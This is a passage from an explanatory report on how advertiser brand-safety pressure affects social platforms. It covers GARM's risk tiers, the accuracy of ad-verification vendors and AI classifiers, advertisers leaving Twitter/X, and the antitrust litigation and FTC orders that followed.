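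Each category has a *floor*, which is content that no ads should support. Above the floor are three tiers of risk, and advertisers choose which to accept. For terrorism, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | Content about terrorism | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Promotion of graphic terrorist activity | None |
| High risk | Disturbing depictions of attacks, or insensitive treatment of them | Only from advertisers that accept high risk |
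| Medium risk | Dramas about terrorism, breaking news and opinion pieces | From advertisers that accept medium risk |
| Low risk | Educational or scientific treatment, and news features | From most advertisers |

A live report from the scene of an attack is therefore in the same tier as a thriller. GARM repeated this pattern in almost every category, sometimes carelessly. For example, the high-risk tier for spam refers to the glamorization of online piracy, apparently because someone copied the wrong line.

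All twelve categories describe what a piece of content shows and how it treats the subject, but none covers how a platform chose the content, who saw it, or how often. The home videos of children that YouTube grouped together in 2019 would have passed a check against these categories, and so would a feed that always picks the angriest acceptable post.

The framework could still affect content rules. GARM wanted to reduce the "availability" of harmful content as well as the money it earned, and it expected platforms to uphold the floor partly through their rules for users. Hill argues that this encouraged platforms to remove too much. GARM rated educational material about sex as low risk, but it judged platforms by how rarely ads ran on harmful content and how effectively they removed violations. A cautious platform could do well on both measures by removing all material about sex.

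The framework was voluntary, as WFA's *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents* (2023) emphasized, but its categories have outlasted GARM. Google still uses the floor to define what is unsafe on YouTube.

### How well the software classifies

Smith and colleagues tested whether vendors agree with one another. Some news sites leave brand-safety ratings visible in their page code, so the researchers could collect ratings of 3,219 articles on 51 sites. The ratings came from DoubleVerify, IAS and the software company Oracle. Forty-four percent of the articles, and 52% of those on general news sites, had an unsafe rating from at least one vendor.

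When two vendors rated the same article, they disagreed 23% of the time on whether it was safe. All three disagreed on 42% of the 89 Forbes articles they had all rated. Vendors that call most articles safe will often agree by chance, so the researchers also calculated a score that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three vendors scored 0.35, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions.

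Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. IAS used 29 categories, DoubleVerify 17 and Oracle 10. The researchers also counted an article as unsafe for IAS if it had any flag, which few advertisers would do. But the vendors also disagreed within matching categories. In 63% of the comparisons where at least one vendor flagged an article, another did not. For hate speech, IAS and Oracle disagreed in 27 of 31 cases.

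The researchers had no independent set of correct answers, so they could not calculate each vendor's accuracy. Some errors were obvious anyway. IAS rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs, and one about plans for an Arizona highway as medium risk for adult content. Oracle labeled a New Yorker article about Black identity as crime. DoubleVerify did not flag a report on exploding pagers in Lebanon for death or injury, although the report mentioned 9 dead and 2,750 injured.

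Newer AI models may do better. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested six models that can process images as well as text. All four researchers worked for Zefr, a verification vendor. They used three groups of videos, 1,500 in total, from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They asked the models whether each video in one group involved drugs, alcohol or tobacco, whether each in another involved death, injury or war, and whether each in the third was for children.

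The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of flagged videos that belonged in the category with the share of videos in the category that the model found. The models scored between 0.86 and 0.91, against 0.98 for professional reviewers. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because a senior colleague checked a sample of their work, whereas the models had to match the finished labels. The models were much cheaper, with the best costing $28 for the whole set and the reviewers $974. All six models are now several generations old, so the gap in accuracy has probably narrowed.

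The models made mistakes similar to those of keyword lists. Every model classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer".

A model with a good F1 score can also raise many false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the top-scoring models, found 98% of the videos that belonged in a category but flagged roughly 23% of those that did not. More than half the test videos belonged in their category. In a feed of 1,000 videos with only 50 risky ones, a model with the same error rates would catch 49 and wrongly flag about 215, so four in five flagged videos would be harmless. The harmless videos in the test may have been unusually difficult, in which case the model would do better on an ordinary feed.

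### Ads beside abusive material

Adalytics, an ad research firm, has published the best-known evidence of dangerous content that vendors missed. It began one investigation after a large brand learned that its ads had run on obscene pages. The brand was paying for pre-bid checks, keyword blocking and checks after purchase, and its agency and vendor had said its campaigns were 100% safe, according to Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology*. On the fan site Fandom, Adalytics found ads on pages with racial slurs in their addresses, and the page code showed that IAS had rated those pages safe.

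DoubleVerify responded that Adalytics had picked out unsuitable pages and engineered the ads on them, and that no customer had complained about the accuracy of its categories. Executives at DoubleVerify and Fandom said that ordinary campaigns rarely reached such pages, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media*. But half a dozen agency buyers and marketers told the magazine that they had serious doubts about vendors' classifications. The magazine also noted that Adalytics had left out Reddit, which doesn't allow the outside code that such checks need.

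In February 2025, Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* reported that ads for major brands had appeared next to explicit images of adults on ImgBB, an image-hosting site where anyone can upload pictures anonymously and hide them from search engines. The evidence came from years of screenshots by an automated web crawler. On one page from November 2024, ads had appeared with what seemed to be an explicit image of a young child, which Adalytics reported to the FBI and child-protection organizations. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had notified ImgBB of child sexual abuse material 27 times between 2021 and 2023. Several advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors had marked every ad they measured on the site as safe or suitable.

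DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) replied that Adalytics had no data showing ads from DoubleVerify's clients beside child abuse material. It said that most of their ads on the site had run next to neutral content, and that the company had blocked tens of thousands of others in the previous 30 days. A DoubleVerify tag on a page did not mean the system had failed, it argued, because the client might have paid only for measurement. It put the site's share of the transactions the company measured at 0.000047%. At the company's average volume for 2025, that is still about 370,000 ads in 30 days.

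DoubleVerify replied that a page with few ads may never reach the threshold for classification. This is reasonable for a firm that cannot read the whole web, and a page that few people see does little harm to advertisers. But people who share illegal images have a strong reason to keep them on obscure pages, so the threshold excludes many of the pages with the worst content.

Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report* (2025) reported that Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who had questioned YouTube in 2019, wrote to DoubleVerify, IAS, Google, Amazon and two industry bodies. In their letter to IAS, published by Blackburn's office, they complained that advertisers could not verify exactly where their ads ran, although IAS had that information. DoubleVerify blocked the site, promised stricter standards for image hosts and created a category that lets clients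 avoid file-sharing sites. IAS now uses the Internet Watch Foundation's lists of known abuse material, according to the British charity's *Strengthening CSAM Detection Through Industry Partnerships*. These measures all concerned ad placement, which may matter more here than on a large platform because a site that depends on ads may close without them.

### Who gets the money

Advertisers also unknowingly fund a lot of misinformation. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (*Nature*, 2024), Ahmad, Sen and colleagues combined ratings of 5,485 websites with records of the ads on them from 2019 to 2021. Professional raters or earlier researchers had identified 1,276 of the sites as publishing misinformation, and about three-quarters of these carried ads.

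Automated buying seems to be the main reason ads appear on misinformation sites. Among the 100 most active advertisers each year, about 80% of those that used automated ad platforms in a given week had ads on misinformation sites that week, compared with 8% of those that didn't. Part of the gap may exist because automated campaigns reach many more sites, but the gap persisted after the researchers accounted for industry and time.

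Ahmad and colleagues then surveyed 442 executives and managers. Only 20% thought their own company's ads had recently appeared on such sites. Most asked the researchers to check, and 81% of the companies the researchers could find in their data had ads there.

To test whether customers would care, the researchers offered 4,039 Americans a $25 gift card from a company of their choice, then let them switch to another card. Before deciding whether to switch, some learned that the company's ads had recently run on misinformation sites. About 4% switched without this information, and learning about the ads raised the rate by 13 percentage points. Those who switched gave up about $10 of what the original card was worth to them. The effect was slightly smaller, at 10 points, when people also learned that automated platforms had placed the ads.

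These results suggest that advertisers have a reason to care, but most people kept their first choice even after being told the fact. Outside an experiment, few customers find out. They would have to receive the information regularly for the threat of losing their business to work as a permanent incentive.

Blocking also deprives legitimate news sites of income. A keyword list that contains "breast" keeps ads off an article about breast cancer research. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate by CHEQ, a company that sells ad-verification software, that American news publishers lost $2.8 billion in 2019 because of wrong or overcautious keyword blocking. The publishers earned $12 billion from digital ads that year, so the loss would be almost a fifth of what they could have made. CHEQ had an interest in making keyword lists look bad, and the figure predates the wide use of AI classification.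 But the AI tools whose ratings Smith and colleagues collected still marked half of general news as unsafe. Advertisers can switch vendors if they dislike the ratings, but publishers have to accept whichever vendors their advertisers use.

### A standing incentive, or a way to sell clean space

Smith and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 decision-makers at companies that spend over $10 million a year on ads. The respondents said they would pay nearly 50% more for a guarantee that their ads would appear only beside safe content. This supports the case for the industry, because such a premium would reward a platform for reducing harm even when no one was boycotting it.

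Advertisers may also benefit directly when the content around their ads is cleaner. Earlier research is mixed, and one study found that controversial YouTube videos did not make the ads before them less effective. In *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, Park and De Freitas (2026) found in field and online experiments that hiding spam, hate speech and similar comments under a brand's ads made the ads more effective. Yet only about 5% of brands pay for tools to manage these comments. A brand can get this benefit by moderating the comments under its own ads, without the platform changing anything else.

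The survey's premium has the same limitation, because it is for safe placements, not a safe platform. Suppose advertisers in the worked example pay $1.50 an hour for guaranteed placements instead of $1. Keeping the old ranking and taking ads off the 5 harmful hours leaves 95 hours to sell and earns $142.50. Changing the objective leaves 92 hours and earns $138. The advantage of keeping the old ranking grows from $3 to $4.50 because each hour sells for more.

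Classification errors can reverse this result. If the software removes ads from 4 harmless hours and the 5 harmful ones, only 91 hours still carry ads, and the platform would earn more by changing the objective. A platform that can't reliably tell harmful content from harmless content therefore has a stronger reason to reduce the harmful content. Better classifiers weaken that reason, and so do GARM's risk tiers, which let the platform sell doubtful hours to advertisers that accept more risk.

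The evidence therefore better fits the second view, that verification lets platforms sell clean placements without changing anything else. Verification probably does push some content off platforms, mainly material below the floor. But to measure harm across a whole platform, vendors would also have to count views without ads. Advertisers pay vendors to track the advertisers' own ads, and an advertiser whose report already shows 99% has little reason to pay for counting the rest.

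## Advertisers' departure from Twitter and X after 2022

The boycotts of YouTube and Facebook put at most about 8% of a year's ad revenue at risk, and most of the advertisers soon returned. Twitter, which Elon Musk bought on October 27, 2022, and renamed X the following July, lost far more. By 2023 its ad revenue was about half its 2021 level, and in 2025 it was lower still. If losing ad revenue were enough to make a platform change what its ranking system optimizes, X should have done so.

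### How much money left

Twitter depended on brand advertisers, the kind most likely to leave. Twitter (2022) reported revenue of $5.08 billion for 2021, its last full year as a public company, with all but $572 million coming from ads. About 85% of the ad revenue came from brand advertising, which tries to make people remember a company, and 15% from direct response. Large and mid-sized customers supplied most of the ad revenue. Facebook had the reverse mix in 2020, so when a famous brand left, one of millions of smaller bidders took the space for slightly less. Twitter presumably had fewer bidders to replace the advertisers that left.

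Later figures come from SpaceX, which now owns X and published its accounts before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. MediaPost's *Musk's SpaceX Plan* gives the yearly ad totals in the table. The other revenue is calculated from the totals in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Until 2024, this revenue came almost entirely from X subscriptions and data licensing, but the 2025 figure also includes Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company, xAI.

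| Year | Ad revenue | Other revenue | Ads' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 89% |
| 2023 | $2.3 billion | $0.6 billion | 78% |
| 2024 | $1.7 billion | $0.9 billion | 66% |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 57% |

SpaceX attributes the $595 million drop in 2024 to "the loss of advertising partners for X". Most of the earlier drop also seems to have followed the takeover. Social Media Today puts Twitter's 2022 revenue at $4.4 billion, about 90% of it from ads, which would mean ad revenue fell from about $4 billion that year to $2.3 billion in 2023. Musk owned the company for only the last nine weeks of 2022.

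### Why advertisers left

The first companies to leave expected Musk to moderate less, as he had promised. General Motors paused its ads the day after the purchase, and General Mills, Audi and Pfizer did the same within a week. Advertisers soon had more reason to worry. As Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) recount in *X under Musk's leadership*, most of Twitter's employees, including many who worked on safety, resigned or lost their jobs, and the company disbanded the council that advised it on moderation. In November 2022 it also began selling the check mark that had shown an account was genuine. Someone posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly then announced that insulin was free, which hurt the brand directly, regardless of where its ads had been running.

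A second group of advertisers, including IBM, Apple and Disney, left in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, then published screenshots of well-known brands' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued Media Matters, alleging that the group had manipulated its feed to produce the pairings. At the end of the month Musk apologized for his post, but also said, with an obscenity, that he did not want the advertisers back. MediaPost attributes part of the lost revenue to his remarks about advertisers, particularly Hollywood studios.

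Brand safety and the conduct of X's owner, Elon Musk, were separate reasons for advertisers to leave, although both came up within days of each other in 2023. X could move ads away from pro-Nazi posts, but any ad on the platform would still be associated with Musk.

Doubts about whether Twitter's ads worked predated Musk's takeover. In early 2022 Twitter was trying to raise direct-response ads, which seek an immediate action such as a purchase, from 15% of its ad revenue to half. When a company that can't trace any sales to its ads leaves a service, it loses little that it can measure. Companies' ads also ran alongside many that broke Twitter's rules. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou, 2024) examined about 35,000 ads from the second half of 2022 and found that about 38% were sexual, which Twitter's ad rules prohibited.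 More than a third of the sexual ads were still up two weeks after they appeared. Almost four of those six months came before the takeover, so Musk was probably not responsible for all of this.

It is unclear how much revenue X lost for each of these reasons. None of them was a complaint about the ranking formula, and a company that left because of Musk's posts would have been unlikely to return if X had reduced the weight the formula gave to replies.

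### Hate speech after the takeover

Musk wrote in December 2022 that views of hate speech on Twitter were continuing to decline. Hickey and colleagues checked this kind of claim with posts from January 2022 to June 9, 2023, roughly when Musk stepped down as chief executive. They sampled random five-minute windows each day and collected English-language posts that contained a term from a list of slurs. Software then discarded posts that did not seem toxic or were mainly sexual. The researchers read 100 random posts from before this filtering and found 44 clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 posts from after it. For comparison, they collected posts containing common words such as "thing".

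Hickey and colleagues estimated that the average week had 2,179 hateful posts before the takeover and 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%. The comparison posts increased by only 8%, so hate speech grew by roughly 38% relative to ordinary activity. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42% and those with transphobic slurs by 260%. The weekly counts are scaled up from a sample of about 3,000 posts, and a longer list of terms would have produced higher counts. An earlier audit, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), had found a larger increase in the first weeks. Hickey and colleagues think the results differ mostly because the earlier list included one more common insult, and because hate speech was already rising just before the purchase.

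That early rise also makes it hard to blame a particular policy. Users may have started posting more hate speech before Musk arrived because they expected looser rules. The largest spike, in April 2023, coincided with anger at the beer brand Bud Light over an ad featuring a transgender woman. Hate speech was still up 44% when the researchers excluded the worst week.

The study also provides some evidence on whether Twitter changed its ranking of hateful posts. In November 2022 Musk announced a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", under which Twitter would leave hateful posts up but demote them so that fewer people saw them, and keep ads off them. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the takeover, so they used likes, which tracked views fairly well in 2023. If Twitter had been showing hateful posts to fewer people, the average number of likes per post should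 have fallen. It rose from 2.4 to 2.7, a slightly larger percentage increase than for the comparison posts, which went from 9.3 to 10.0. Demotion could still have had some effect if more of the people who enjoy such posts had joined or become active.

Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%. Likes on the comparison posts rose by less, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It reports an increase of 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%.

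Musk had also promised to defeat spam bots, which matters to advertisers because bots don't buy the products they are shown. Hickey and colleagues used three methods to find coordinated accounts, such as those that posted the same hashtags in the same order. They found no significant drop in those accounts' activity after the purchase with any of the three methods.

X cut off the researchers' access to its data during their study. Their measurements end five months before the second group of advertisers left, so they can't show whether that departure affected hate speech.

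### What X did in response

X's clearest responses aimed to reassure advertisers. In June 2023 Musk made Linda Yaccarino, who had run advertising at the media company NBCUniversal, chief executive. X also let verification vendors such as DoubleVerify check where ads ran.

X left the values of the weights in its ranking formula out of the code it released in 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether it has also changed them since the advertisers left, for example by lowering the weight of replies.

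In January 2025 Musk wrote that X's algorithm was pushing too much negativity, which increased the time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent, and that the goal was to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". He was promising to change the objective, and he presented the change as a benefit to users, not as a concession to advertisers. None of the fifteen actions that the 2026 system predicts directly measures regret, although muting or blocking an author may be a rough sign of it. In a 2026 filing quoted by Social Media Today, SpaceX told investors that it intended to raise X's revenue partly by "increasing engagement across our users".

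### Why the loss did not force a change

If ad prices in the worked example had fallen by half, doing nothing would have earned $50 and changing the objective would have earned $92. X's loss was about that large and has lasted for years, but two assumptions in the example did not hold for X.

One condition for a boycott to correct a harmful objective is that advertisers return once the objective changes. X's advertisers never offered to do that. Campaign groups had urged them to leave if Musk weakened moderation, which concerns content rules rather than the system's objective, and most companies left separately and for their own reasons. Even an owner who wanted them back would have had trouble working out how much revenue any given change would bring back.

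The second assumption is that the platform's owner will choose whatever earns the most, which Musk didn't have to do. Twitter's shareholders had been able to sell their shares or sue, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay $809.5 million to settle a class action by some of them. After the purchase, there were no public shareholders for more than three years. Losing advertisers still hurt because Musk had borrowed about $13 billion for the deal, but he responded by cutting costs. He also tolerated large losses. In 2023 the company took a non-cash write-down of $3.8 billion on its assets, more than that year's ad revenue, mainly because he had abandoned the Twitter name.

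X then became part of larger companies that Musk also controlled. xAI acquired it in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX went public on June 12, 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so outside investors own part of X again. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026) drew attention to a warning in SpaceX's filing that Musk's statements could affect the company's "relationships with customers". Investors who dislike that risk can sell their shares, but they can't outvote Musk, because some of his shares carry ten votes each and SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering.

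Musk's control of X allowed him to ignore advertisers if he wanted to. Control alone doesn't explain X's behavior, since Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes at Meta, has done more to keep advertisers content.

Other income made this easier. Between 2023 and 2025, annual ad revenue fell by $479 million, but revenue from subscriptions, data licensing and other sources grew by $719 million. That did not make up for the roughly $2.2 billion lost between 2021 and 2023. Only about 4.4 million of X's 550 million users paid for a subscription in early 2026, and Axios calculated in *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* that X and xAI together earned about a third less in the first quarter of that year than Twitter alone had in the quarter before the takeover. Subscribers also may not want what advertisers want, and in the model by Liu and colleagues, charging users can lead a platform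 to stop moderating.

X's posts are also useful to Musk without any ads, because they help train Grok and keep it up to date. This gives SpaceX a reason besides advertising to care about what people post. SpaceX warned investors in its filing that its AI could be held back if X lost users or the quality of their posts fell.

Advertisers matter much less to SpaceX, X's owner, than they did to Twitter. Ads supplied about 90% of Twitter's revenue in 2021, while X's ads supplied about 10% of SpaceX's in 2025. SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that $7.6 billion of it came from AI, driven by leases of computing power, the coding tool Cursor and Grok. If X sold ads at its average 2025 rate, they brought in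 about 3% of the quarter's revenue, so losing every advertiser would have reduced SpaceX's revenue by less than it grew in a few weeks.

A customer can still be large enough to have leverage over SpaceX. The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, as Garfinkle and Oreskovic (2026) reported in *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*. About six weeks of those payments equal what X's advertisers paid in all of 2025. Anthropic can also end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. But X's ranking doesn't affect the computing power that Anthropic buys.

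### Who came back

X's ad revenue rose by $116 million in 2025, about a fifth of its decline the year before. In January 2026 its head of advertising, Monique Pintarelli, said that nearly all of its top 100 advertisers had returned and that some were spending at least as much as before the takeover. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* reports that X gave no names or amounts when asked.

The data Digiday found are less encouraging for X. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, just over six in ten of the platform's biggest advertisers in 2022 were still buying ads there, but were spending a fraction of what they had before. Ebiquity, which audits advertising for large multinationals, counted 40 clients that advertised on X in 2022, 25 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, though the last figure was provisional. Pintarelli's claim could be close to the truth even if most of the money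 had not come back. If 100 companies that had each spent $10 million returned and spent $1 million each, X would still be missing 90% of their earlier spending.

The recovery stalled in the first quarter of 2026, when ad revenue was $100 million lower than a year earlier, a drop equal to more than a fifth of average quarterly ad sales in 2025. SpaceX attributed the drop to a rebuild of its advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. There was also an outcry that quarter over sexualized images Grok had made of real people, but SpaceX did not mention it as a cause.

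Some companies may have resumed advertising on X without knowing it. Under a 2023 deal, Google sells some of X's ad space through its automated system. The space is cheap, so Google's software may favor it unless an advertiser excludes X. A consultant who checks companies' Google accounts told Digiday that X kept turning up in the accounts of companies that did not review where their ads ran, and that most of them did not know why.

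Other advertisers seem to have returned out of caution. X sued a group of advertisers in 2024, and Musk became a senior adviser to President Trump in January 2025. In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that a lawyer for X had called the advertising group Interpublic and urged it to get its clients to spend more. Interpublic needed the government's approval for a merger at the time, and people there took the call as a threat. Digiday concluded that many advertisers had returned but spent the bare minimum, enough to ease tensions with Musk. These companies were responding to pressure from X, and they paid it without getting any change in its content or how it ranked that content.

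## US antitrust action against shared advertiser standards

In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and some of its members, claiming that they had broken antitrust law by agreeing to withhold their ads. Within days the federation closed GARM, the alliance behind the industry's shared brand-safety categories. X lost the case in March 2026 and appealed. By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, had begun to restrict how the largest advertising agencies choose where to spend. A company may still pull its own ads, but coordinating with others has become riskier, and a boycott would probably need that coordination to be strong enough to change a ranking system.

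### Why advertisers need one another

In the worked example, the platform would have earned more by changing its objective only if advertisers had kept the price more than about 3.2% below $1 until it did. Suppose each of 200 advertisers supplies 0.5% of a platform's revenue, and nobody buys the ad space of those that leave. At least seven would have to leave, cutting revenue by 3.5%, to pass that threshold. If other bidders make up ten-elevenths of each loss, as the mattress shop did when the soft-drink company left the auction, about 70 would have to leave.

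Each of those companies has to trust the others to stay away. A company that leaves by itself gives up its ads and changes nothing, while one that stays may get cheaper ads, as the skincare brand did in 2020. The companies also have to want the same thing. If half of them would settle for safer placements, the platform can win those companies back and wait for the rest to return. A trade body can help with both problems by writing down a common demand and showing each member what the others are doing.

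Such cooperation can be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't apply to a decision a company makes by itself. In United States v. Colgate & Co. (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a business may generally choose whom it deals with.

Courts distrust agreements among buyers because buyers can use them to push prices down. If the soft-drink company, which bids $12, persuades the mattress shop not to bid its $11, it gets the same ad space for $10 instead of $11. A boycott over hate speech also takes bids away from the platform and lowers its prices, but the boycotters go without the ads.

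A *group boycott* is an agreement among companies not to do business with another company. In a classic 1959 case, a small appliance store in San Francisco alleged that the bigger store next door had persuaded manufacturers not to supply it. The Supreme Court held that such an arrangement would be illegal. It could bring the bigger store its rival's customers and leave shoppers with less choice.

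A private company that sues must also show *antitrust injury*, a loss caused by whatever made the conduct bad for competition. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* explains this requirement. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled against bowling-alley operators who complained that the equipment maker Brunswick had bought failing alleys and kept them open. The operators had lost money only because they faced more competition. Government agencies don't have to show antitrust injury, but they still have to prove that the conduct broke the law.

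### X's lawsuit and the end of GARM

X sued a few weeks after the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organizing companies and agencies to cut off money to disfavored platforms, podcasts and news outlets. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022, that dozens more cut their spending substantially, and that the boycott cost it billions of dollars. The defendants included the federation, Mars, Nestlé, Tyson, CVS, Abbott, Colgate-Palmolive, Lego, Shell and the Danish energy company Ørsted. X also sued Pinterest, which competes with it for advertising.

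The timing of the departures could support either side. Eighteen companies might have left within two months because they had agreed to, or because each had seen Twitter lay off its moderators and sell check marks to impostors. The defendants argued that the facts suggested only individual decisions. They accused X of trying to "win at the courthouse business it lost in the free market", as quoted in MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit*. They also pointed out that X had not said in its complaint who made the supposed agreement, or when or where.

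The federation maintained that GARM's standards were voluntary, but it closed the alliance, saying the allegations had drained its resources. No judge had yet examined X's claim, and a judge rejected it more than 19 months later.

Companies also had reason to be wary of joining a successor. A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust case collects three times its losses, and it can collect the whole sum from any one participant in the agreement. If a court found that a boycott had cost a platform $500 million, each company that had joined could owe up to $1.5 billion, however little it had spent on ads there.

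### Judge Boyle's ruling

Judge Jane Boyle, of the federal court for northern Texas, dismissed X's lawsuit on March 26, 2026. She ruled that X would have no antitrust claim even if the advertisers had agreed to leave, and did not decide whether they had. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reported that she did not consider lost revenue, or having to cut prices, enough on its own to support a claim.

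She reasoned that this alleged boycott differed from the one against the appliance store. X had not claimed that the advertisers wanted to help another social media company corner the market. It said Pinterest had benefited, but not that the advertisers had agreed to buy from Pinterest or anyone else instead of X. They also hadn't tried to stop other companies from advertising on X. They had "merely decided that they would not buy from X", she wrote.

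Boyle dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, so X cannot amend and refile them. She dismissed the claims against Ørsted and some other foreign companies without prejudice because her court had no jurisdiction over them. The video site Rumble also failed in a suit in the same district against the federation, Diageo and the agency group WPP. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that the court found problems with jurisdiction, venue and the claim itself.

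Boyle's reasoning seems to cover a boycott over ranking too. If a group of advertisers agreed to stay off a platform until it gave replies less weight in its ranking, they would be withholding only their own money, without steering it to a rival or stopping anyone else from buying ads there. By her account, the platform would have no antitrust claim against them.

### The appeal

X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, then settled with the federation it had accused of leading the boycott. Holt reported the settlement on July 29 in *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). X and the federation said in a joint statement that the agreement "resets the relationship between the two organizations", according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026).

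In August, X asked the Fifth Circuit to revive its suit against the advertisers, arguing that Boyle "asked the wrong questions and gave the wrong answers", as quoted in Law360's *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*. Later that month the Justice Department took X's side, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Its support matters beyond this case because the department can bring its own antitrust cases without having to show antitrust injury.

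Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that Boyle was wrong to require a competitor's involvement. Yun says that members of a trade association who bargain jointly for better terms directly harm the company they are bargaining with. Yun cites three Supreme Court cases. One of them, about Indiana dentists who jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, shows that an illegal agreement need not be about price. However, the government brought all three cases, so none involved a private plaintiff, who would have had to show antitrust injury.

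The American Antitrust Institute supported neither side, but agreed that Boyle had made a mistake. In its view, she merged the question of whether the boycott harmed competition with that of whether X's loss was the right kind of loss. If a court assumes the boycott was illegal, X's lost sales clearly resulted from it. Even if the Fifth Circuit accepts this correction, it could still dismiss the suit for failing to show harm to competition.

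In the latest filing, made in the autumn, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands asked the Fifth Circuit to uphold the dismissal of X's suit. According to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, they argued that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought the company. The appeal was still undecided in early November 2026.

### The FTC's orders against the agencies

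The FTC targeted advertising agencies, which decide where to place ads for many companies. In 2025 it let Omnicom buy Interpublic on the condition that the merged company would not direct clients' ad spending based on political viewpoints unless the clients asked it to. The merger was pending when X's lawyer urged Interpublic to get its clients to spend more on X.

On April 15, 2026, less than three weeks after Boyle's ruling, the FTC (2026) announced that it and eight states had sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over what it called collusion between the country's largest advertising agencies. All three settled. Havas settled in June, so the orders now cover what were the six largest agency groups before Omnicom bought Interpublic. The agencies admitted nothing, and because they settled, no court has tested the evidence against them.

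The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP, in its American media-buying business, from agreeing with rival agencies to restrict business with any publisher over its news or its political or social commentary. "Publisher" includes any website or app that sells ad space to WPP, so the term covers social platforms.

The order also restricts what WPP does independently of its rivals. WPP may not use its own exclusion lists, or ratings bought from someone else, to direct clients' ads based on political or ideological viewpoints, journalistic standards set by a third party, or commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Viewpoints include opinions about whether reporting is true, so WPP cannot avoid a site on its own initiative because it considers the site's content "misinformation". Fraudulent content is exempt.

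Clients keep more freedom than their agencies. If a cereal company tells WPP to keep its ads off sites that spread false claims about vaccines, WPP can draw up or acquire a list of such sites for that client. But it can't offer that list to a soup company, or apply it to every client by default. The soup company has to ask for its own list. Many advertisers never will, since most of the executives Ahmad and colleagues surveyed didn't think their ads were appearing on misinformation sites.

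The order defines a viewpoint broadly, to include opinions expressed "in any content or by any person". WPP would probably break the order if it put X on a general exclusion list because of Musk's political posts. It could still recommend against advertising on X if ads there produced too few sales. Pornography and graphic violence seem to fall outside the three grounds, but hate speech is a harder case because some of it expresses an ideology.

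The three grounds do not include how a platform ranks posts, so WPP could apparently advise all its clients to avoid any feed that heavily weights angry replies, as long as this was not a pretext for avoiding particular opinions. WPP could not agree on such a policy with Publicis if it restricted business with a platform because of the platform's news or political posts. Social feeds mix those posts with everything else, so a joint policy about a feed would be hard to keep within the order.

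The order lasts ten years. For the first five, WPP employs a monitor, approved by FTC staff, who takes complaints from outsiders and reports to the agency each year, though the FTC's chairman can end the arrangement early. WPP must also file annual reports over that period, including how many times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested because of political ideology. Clients can still legally request these exclusions, but a company with other business before the government might avoid doing so because the government receives the counts.

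### NewsGuard's challenge

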